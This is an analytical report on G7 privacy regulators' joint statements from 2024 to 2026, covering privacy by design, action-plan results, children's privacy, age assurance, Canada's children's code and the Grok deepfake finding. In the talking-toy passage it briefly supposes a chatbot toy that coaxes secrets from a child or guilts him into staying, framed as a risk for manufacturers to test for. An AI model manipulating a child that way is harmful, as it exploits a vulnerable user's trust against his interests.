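1. A company designs its product with privacy in mind. It considers what personal data it needs, secures that data, and explains any use that people would not expect.
2. People see that the company takes their privacy seriously, so they trust the product.
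3. Because they trust it, more of them use it.
4. Wider use makes the company more successful and contributes to growth.

The regulators also warned that companies may risk their place in the market if they suffer a breach, misuse data or make it hard for people to exercise their rights.

They also listed five practical considerations. For example, a company building an app to write up doctors' appointments might first ask whether it needs the personal data, such as whether it must keep a recording once the doctor has approved the notes. It would then assess the risks, such as recording a relative who has not agreed, and update the assessment as the app changes. To reduce those risks, it could process speech on the doctor's computer and test new features on synthetic records. It would design the app so that patients can get copies of their information and have it erased. After launch, it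 would keep checking that these measures worked, for example that deleted recordings did not remain in backups.

This is sensible advice, and the regulators encouraged companies to follow it even where no law requires them to. But they set no thresholds, so a company could follow every step and still decide that it needed a lot of data.

The economic claims have much less support. The regulators cited no study or market data to show that privacy by design increases trust, that trust increases use, or that the benefits exceed the costs. They mentioned surveys only to show how many teenagers have smartphones.

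Dufresne continued to make the argument after the meeting. In January 2026, he told a parliamentary committee that privacy was "a strategic and competitive asset" for organisations, according to the House of Commons of Canada transcript. Solomon similarly presented Bill C-36 as a foundation for AI innovation and public trust, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. The idea's popularity with officials does not show that it is true, though it is plainly useful for winning support from governments and businesses.

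In a statement dated the same day as the Rome text, Anitec-Assinform (2024), an Italian technology industry association, warned that complex and sometimes conflicting interpretations of privacy rules can hold back growth, especially for start-ups and other small companies. This complaint is about inconsistent regulation rather than privacy by design, and it fits Dufresne's case for common standards. However, the four steps leave out this burden on businesses.

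ChatGPT is a difficult case for the argument because people adopted it in enormous numbers while OpenAI was using practices that Canadian regulators later found unlawful. Rapid uptake therefore does not require good privacy practice. Privacy may still help a business, since better protection might have attracted even more users, particularly hospitals and law firms with confidential information. But many users could not have known how OpenAI had collected its training data, so their trust could hardly have depended on it.

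The people in the training data had even less influence. Although a patient who distrusts the appointment app can ask the doctor not to use it, someone described in a scraped forum post cannot withdraw it from a model's training by refusing to use ChatGPT. Consumer trust gives a company little reason to protect people who are not its customers, so they need more protection from the law.

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities also wrote that there will "always" be a practical way to achieve technology's promise while respecting privacy. The British Columbia and Alberta findings on scraped data make this hard to accept. Under those provinces' laws, a company may have to give up some uses of data that would improve its product.

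### From rights to growth

The joint statements used less human rights language in 2025 than in 2024. In Rome the regulators wrote of "privacy, data protection and other fundamental rights and freedoms" and referred repeatedly to human rights. The 2025 statement contains neither "fundamental rights" nor "human rights". It still calls privacy a condition of "individual freedom, dignity, and autonomy", but it refers more often to "applicable" rights, meaning whatever rights a country's law provides.

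The regulators emphasized economic benefits more in 2025 than in 2024. The Rome text mentions innovation and benefits to society, but not markets or economic growth. In 2025 the regulators described attention to privacy as "a driver of economic success and societal growth" and said it could help companies "seize market opportunities".

The action plans changed too. In the plan they adopted in Rome, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities promised to monitor AI legislation, including the role it gave to data protection authorities. Their next plan omits this promise and commits them to supporting the G7 ministers' aim of "widespread adoption" of secure and trustworthy AI.

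The wording differs partly because the Rome statement was about regulators and the 2025 statement was about innovation and children. Dufresne still spoke of "other fundamental rights and freedoms" when he opened the Chelsea meeting and of "the fundamental right to privacy" that December. The regulators gave no reason for the new wording. They welcomed the leaders' statement on AI and prosperity but did not say it had prompted the change.

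### Promises and results

The action plan now in force is the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2025) plan for 2026, dated 10 December 2025. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement for Privacy-Preserving Age Assurance* (2026), adopted in Paris, confusingly refers to an action plan adopted in June 2025, and its footnote links to the October 2024 plan from Rome. Yet the commitment it quotes, to "remain attentive" to the effect of new technologies on children's privacy, comes from the December 2025 plan. The CNIL also attributes the 2026 plan to the December meeting and lists no newer plan among the documents adopted in Paris.

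In their June 2025 communiqué, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities said their working groups aimed to finish several projects for adoption that December. The results were uneven:

| Plan | Result by the end of the Paris meeting, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Good practice for assessing third-party technology suppliers | Listed as 2025 work in the new plan, but no separate paper among the published outcomes |
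| Format for sharing enforcement cases | Adopted by the working group in 2025; Japan's PPC then worked on a repository of public cases |
| Exchange of knowledge on agentic AI | Discussion in Paris and a promise to keep sharing information, but no joint statement |
| Paper on connected home devices | Adopted in Paris, six months late |
| Work on data free flow with trust | Position paper adopted in December 2025 |
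| New agreements between pairs of regulators, an idea from the Rome plan | Agreements between Canada and France and between Canada and Japan, signed in December 2025 |

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner Dufresne concludes G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities Roundtable* (2025), Dufresne signed a declaration of cooperation with the CNIL and a memorandum with the PPC to make it easier to share information from investigations abroad. These agreements are among the more useful results because PIPEDA limits such sharing.

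In June 2025 the regulators intended the enforcement format to cover planned and ongoing investigations as well as finished ones. So far it has led to something narrower, a repository for public cases, which they welcomed in Paris. A regulator can use it to learn how a colleague dealt with an earlier complaint, but will not find the confidential evidence it might need for a current one.

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Data Free Flow with Trust position paper* (2025) also makes limited progress. The regulators endorsed principles that the Global Privacy Assembly had already adopted, including independent oversight and legal remedies, and asked governments to invest in standard contracts and certification. They acknowledged that more work was needed and did not resolve the differences between transfer systems that they had identified in 2024.

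It is harder to tell how far the regulators' work on suppliers fell short of the plan. In the 2026 plan, they listed both the supplier work and the connected-devices paper as "completed in 2025", although they did not adopt the paper until the following June. "Completed" may therefore mean that a working group had finished its part. The connected-devices paper includes a short principle on accountability when manufacturers use outside suppliers, but that is much less than the promised guide to assessing suppliers.

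That guide would be especially useful for agentic AI. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a trip. It reads their email to find the dates, takes their passport number from a stored document and sends it to an airline's website. One company may have built the underlying model, another the agent and a third the booking tool. If the passport number reaches the wrong recipient, a regulator must work out which company was responsible. In their Paris communiqué, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities recognised the growing complexity of this supply chain, along with agents' autonomy and the reduced role of human decisions.

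After the December meeting, Germany's regulator said the G7 privacy authorities had committed to joint projects on AI agents, cybersecurity and smart glasses, according to MLex's *Agentic AI, data transfers among G7 privacy authorities' 2026 projects* (2025). The action plan's wording is weaker, with the regulators agreeing to study technologies that "may warrant further collaboration". They issued no joint statement on agents in Paris, the law firm A&O Shearman confirms in *G7 data protection and privacy authorities discuss key data protection issues*. The CNIL published its own note on agents with a French advisory council on 20 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Commission for Information Technology and Civil Liberties*.

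## Children's privacy, from AI toys to age checks

The 2023 Tokyo statement mentioned children only in passing. In Rome the following year, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities issued a separate *Statement on AI and Children* (2024). The Garante and the OPC led the work on it, according to that year's communiqué (G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities, 2024), so it has the clearest Canadian contribution of the joint statements.

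The regulators considered children especially vulnerable because they know less about digital privacy, are still developing and have little life experience. The regulators' three main concerns were automated decisions, manipulation and the training of AI models.

The regulators worried that decisions made by software could discriminate against children, and that families would often not know that software had made a decision or what data it had used. Parents need that information to challenge a decision, for example when a school uses software to choose which pupils get extra reading help and the software has the wrong marks for their child.

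Manipulation can be more personal, as when a child becomes attached to an AI toy or online companion, confides in it, and follows suggestions that are against her interests. The regulators also included deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of a person, under manipulation, and gave the example of software that turns an ordinary photograph of a child into a sexual image.

Developers may train AI on children's information from public websites or connected devices, and the regulators warned that this can violate children's privacy rights. The ChatGPT investigation later gave this concern some support, since OpenAI had not excluded websites aimed at children from its early training data.

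The regulators said their concerns came from recent experience as supervisors, but they cited no cases or figures. Their text is better read as a list of plausible risks than as evidence of how often children suffer harm.

The G7 privacy authorities asked developers to build privacy into products that children are likely to use, write an assessment of the risks, and consider making separate versions for children. They also asked developers to reduce the risks of addiction, manipulation and discrimination, and to protect children from commercial profiling. Developers were to document limits on the use of children's data in training and on what a model may produce, and to explain their systems well enough for families to make informed choices.

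The limits on output matter because a chatbot can manipulate a child without leaking or misusing any stored record. They are also at the edge of what privacy regulators have the power to enforce, because it is not obvious which privacy rule a company has broken if a child cannot stop talking to its chatbot.

### What "best interests of the child" adds

The 2024 statement relies on the "best interests of the child" without defining the term. In 2025 the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities took a definition from the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, under which children's well-being and rights must be primary considerations in decisions that affect them, directly or indirectly.

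Ordinary privacy rules mostly require a company to have a legal ground for using data, to need it, and to keep it safe. A video app could meet all these requirements and still use a ten-year-old's viewing history, recorded with her father's consent and stored securely, to pick the videos most likely to keep her awake past midnight. Under the best-interests standard, the company must also ask whether this use is good for her.

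The standard can also be a reason not to exclude children. The regulators wrote that children are entitled to be "active digital citizens", so a company that simply bans them may be neglecting their interests. But the regulators did not say how to weigh protection against participation, or what a company should do when a parent and a teenager disagree.

### A talking toy

Suppose Leo, who is six, gets a stuffed bear that runs on a chatbot. When he speaks, the bear records him and sends the recording to the manufacturer. Software turns his speech into text, another company's language model writes a reply, and the bear speaks it. In one afternoon the bear could collect Leo's voice, his older sister's voice in the background, and his account of an argument between his parents.

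The 2024 statement covers the risk that Leo will confide in the bear. For the device itself, there is a paper on connected products in the home, which the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2026) adopted in Paris after the ICO had led the work. It contains ten principles for smart televisions, voice assistants, connected toys and similar products. A manufacturer that followed both texts might proceed like this:

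1. **Recording:** The bear has no screen, so a light or a spoken message shows when it is listening. It records only while Leo presses its paw.
2. **Choice:** Leo's parents get a short explanation when they set up the bear and can later change their minds. Leo gets a version he can understand.
3. **Conversation:** The manufacturer tests whether the bear coaxes secrets out of children or begs them not to leave, and documents the limits it has placed on the model.
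4. **Suppliers:** The manufacturer checks how the language model company protects the data it receives.
5. **Storage:** The manufacturer deletes each recording once the bear has replied, unless it has a specific need to keep it.
6. **Training:** Leo's conversations stay out of the data for future models.
7. **Default settings:** Location tracking and behavioural advertising are off when the parents open the box. Profiling and data sharing are also off, or at their most private setting.

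The paw button, the deletion after each reply and the ban on training are one way of applying the principles, which are less specific. For example, the regulators wrote that companies should keep data no longer than necessary but set no maximum storage period, so a manufacturer could argue that it needs the recordings to improve the bear.

The defaults are probably the most useful part, since they protect Leo even if his parents never open the settings. They offer less protection to other people in the room. The regulators recognised that home devices can monitor relatives and visitors, but none of the ten principles specifically covers a visiting friend whose parents have never seen the privacy notice.

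The 2026 paper is mainly about tracking, such as by software that recognises what is playing on a television, and its principles do not mention AI. They do warn against deceptive design that gets children to reveal more than necessary, which could cover a bear that asks for secrets. They less clearly cover a bear that makes Leo feel guilty for going to bed, and the 2024 statement covers that only in general terms.

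### From parental consent to age checks

Half of the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' 2025 statement dealt with children's privacy, and the rest made the economic case for privacy. The authorities suggested limiting the tracking of "users known to be children" and recommended privacy notices suited to a child's age, risk assessments that consider children's experience, and parental consent for some uses of data. Every G7 jurisdiction already required such consent in at least some cases.

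Much of this depends on a company knowing which of its users are children. A website that doesn't ask users their age can track a twelve-year-old as if she were an adult. The regulators noted that many jurisdictions had introduced or were considering age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or verifying a user's age online. They accepted it where it was necessary and proportionate, but left the details to existing guidance.

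On 20 June 2025, the day after the date on that statement, the regulators attended a symposium on protecting minors online. Members of Canada's national youth advisory committee took part, according to CNIL's *Responsible innovation and the protection of minors* (2025). The discussion came too late to shape the statement.

A year later in Paris, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities issued a statement on age assurance. They said it may be appropriate, for example, when less intrusive measures would not reduce a risk to children as effectively, or when national law sets a minimum age for a service or bars children from certain content, such as pornography.

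They listed seven principles. Companies should collect and keep no more data than they need, secure it, and never use an age check to identify, track or profile people. Companies should also build privacy in from the start, explain the check in terms that children understand, and respect free expression and access to information. The check must work well enough to justify its use.

The regulators warned that "indiscriminate use" of age assurance could seriously threaten people's rights and freedoms. They described age assurance as one tool among several, alongside parental controls and teaching children and adults about digital risks.

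### Checking everyone to protect some

A website that wants to keep out children under 16 usually has to check the ages of older users too. If a service has a million users and 50,000 of them are under 16, it may have to ask the other 950,000 to prove their age. Some might have to upload an identity document or let software estimate their age from their face. Age checks meant to protect children's privacy could therefore create a new collection of sensitive data about everyone.

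Dufresne's office had addressed this problem in more detail the month before, in guidance he presented on 4 May 2026. He said he wanted age assurance to make children safer "without creating undue impacts on privacy" (LaCasse, 2026, *OPC's Dufresne touts new age assurance guides, teases AI enforcement updates*). His support for age assurance is cautious, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada wrote in *Assessing whether and how to use age assurance* that age checks "should not be the default condition for accessing the Internet".

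Under that guidance, a website that wants to keep children out must be able to point to a legal requirement or a harm specific to children. If its own data practices cause the harm, it should first consider changing them. A site could, for instance, stop using behavioural advertising for anyone who appears to be a child. It could also give everyone the protection it planned for children, which would remove the need to know anyone's age. If only a trivial number of children visit a site, it should not use age checks to protect them from its data practices.

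The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada also wants people to prove that they are above an age, rather than below it. For example, a gaming site that allows private messages from strangers can keep them off by default and check the ages only of users who want to turn them on. Children, and adults who don't want the messages, are then protected without handing over any data.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Designing age assurance to be privacy-protective* sets out how companies that run age checks can limit what each party learns. The provider must delete the document or face image once it has a result, and should normally send the website only an age range or a yes or no. It must not keep such data even as evidence for a future investigation. It must also look for groups that its method treats unfairly, such as people whose skin tone makes facial estimates less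 accurate or newcomers without the right documents.

The strongest protection is "double anonymity". A user proves their age once to a provider, which puts a reusable credential in an app on their phone. When they visit a restricted website, the app confirms only that they are over 18. The website does not learn the user's name, and the provider does not learn which site they visited. The European Commission and regulators in France and Spain have shown that this can work. The OPC strongly encourages double anonymity but does not require it.

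These measures go a long way towards preventing misuse after an age check, but they do less to reduce the number of people who must take one. Canada also has no widely used digital credential that could prove age, according to the OPC policy note described in Biometric Update's *Canada regulator backs privacy-preserving age assurance*. In the office's polling, 86 per cent of Canadians had little or no trust in social media companies to protect their information. Some would probably give up a lawful service rather than take the check.

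The OPC took part in a 2025 international review of children's websites and apps that found gaps in age checks, according to Promislow, Poirier and colleagues (2026) in *Global Privacy Sweep Highlights Growing Expectations for Children's Privacy Online*.

The G7 limits on age checks are weakest when a law requires everyone to be checked. The Paris statement treats a statutory minimum age as a possible reason for age assurance, but the regulators did not say when such a law would itself be disproportionate. Canada's Bill C-34 would bar people under 16 from having social media accounts. If it passes, a platform could cite it as the legal reason for age checks, however many adults it had to check.

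Courts may impose limits that privacy regulators cannot. On 14 August 2026, France's Constitutional Council struck down the core of a similar law, according to the Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Why Bill C-34’s Social Media Ban for Kids Is Unconstitutional* (2026). The privacy lawyer who writes the blog expects much the same result in Canada because a general ban is too broad and not closely enough connected to the risks. However, Canada has a different constitution, and no Canadian court has tested this prediction.

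Dufresne has not opposed age-limit legislation as such. On 1 December 2026, he told MPs that Bill C-34 and a Senate bill on children's access to pornography could coexist (Collins, 2026, *Privacy commissioner offers support for C-34 coexisting with Senate pornography bill*).

Dufresne's office visibly influenced the Paris statement, but it is hard to measure how much. In the statement, the G7 regulators took note of the OPC's guidance, along with texts from the EU's data protection board, the FTC and an international group of regulators.

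### Canada's children's privacy code

The OPC has not fully settled either of its two projects for children. Comments on the age assurance guidance closed on 4 August 2026, and no revised version had appeared by early December. The office issued its children's privacy code on 20 October but will accept feedback on it until 20 January 2027, according to the OPC's *Consultation on the development of a Children’s Privacy Code*.

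The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Children's privacy code* (2026) applies PIPEDA to services that children use. It is more concrete than the G7 statements. It says services should start at their highest privacy setting, with location data and public profiles off. Any use of data that the service does not need should require a separate opt-in, and companies should not build profiles of children. Privacy impact assessments are only "encouraged", even for higher-risk products.

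The code also adjusts consent to a child's age, as the Canadian Privacy Law Blog (2026) explains. The bear's manufacturer would need consent from Leo's parents and should give him a simple explanation in words or pictures. If his sister is 14, she would generally decide for herself. This partly answers a question the G7 regulators left open, though a company must still consider whether a particular teenager understands the choice.

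Young people contributed to the code through consultations and a youth council. They complained mainly that they had too little control and that companies did not explain things in language suited to their age. According to the blog, they were not asking to be kept off the internet.

The code is guidance, and the courts ultimately decide what PIPEDA requires, as the Canadian Privacy Law Blog also points out. Some of the code's "musts" restate the law, while others are Dufresne's interpretation. The code may also lose its legal basis, because Bill C-36 would replace PIPEDA's private-sector rules, according to *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026). A new regulator would then have to decide how much of the code to keep.

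### Deepfakes of children

Age checks and private defaults protect children who use a service, but they do little for a girl whose classmate uploads her photograph to an image generator, because she may never have used it.

In their Paris communiqué, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities discussed the spread of AI tools that make intimate images of people, including children, without their consent. They noted some members' enforcement action and reminders that developers must prevent such images, as well as efforts to persuade parents to share fewer photographs of their children, especially on public profiles. That advice may reduce the number of pictures available, but it would not have stopped the classmate, whereas safeguards in the image generator could have.

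Dufresne reached a similar conclusion about X Corp. and xAI on 11 June 2026. He found that they had broken PIPEDA by launching the Grok chatbot's image tool without proper safeguards, and that many of the resulting sexual deepfakes targeted women and children, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). At one point users could make more than 6,000 such images an hour, according to Bryant's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*. BetaKit reported in *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* that the companies disputed Dufresne's conclusions and xAI agreed to only some of his recommendations, so his office considered X's violation to be continuing.
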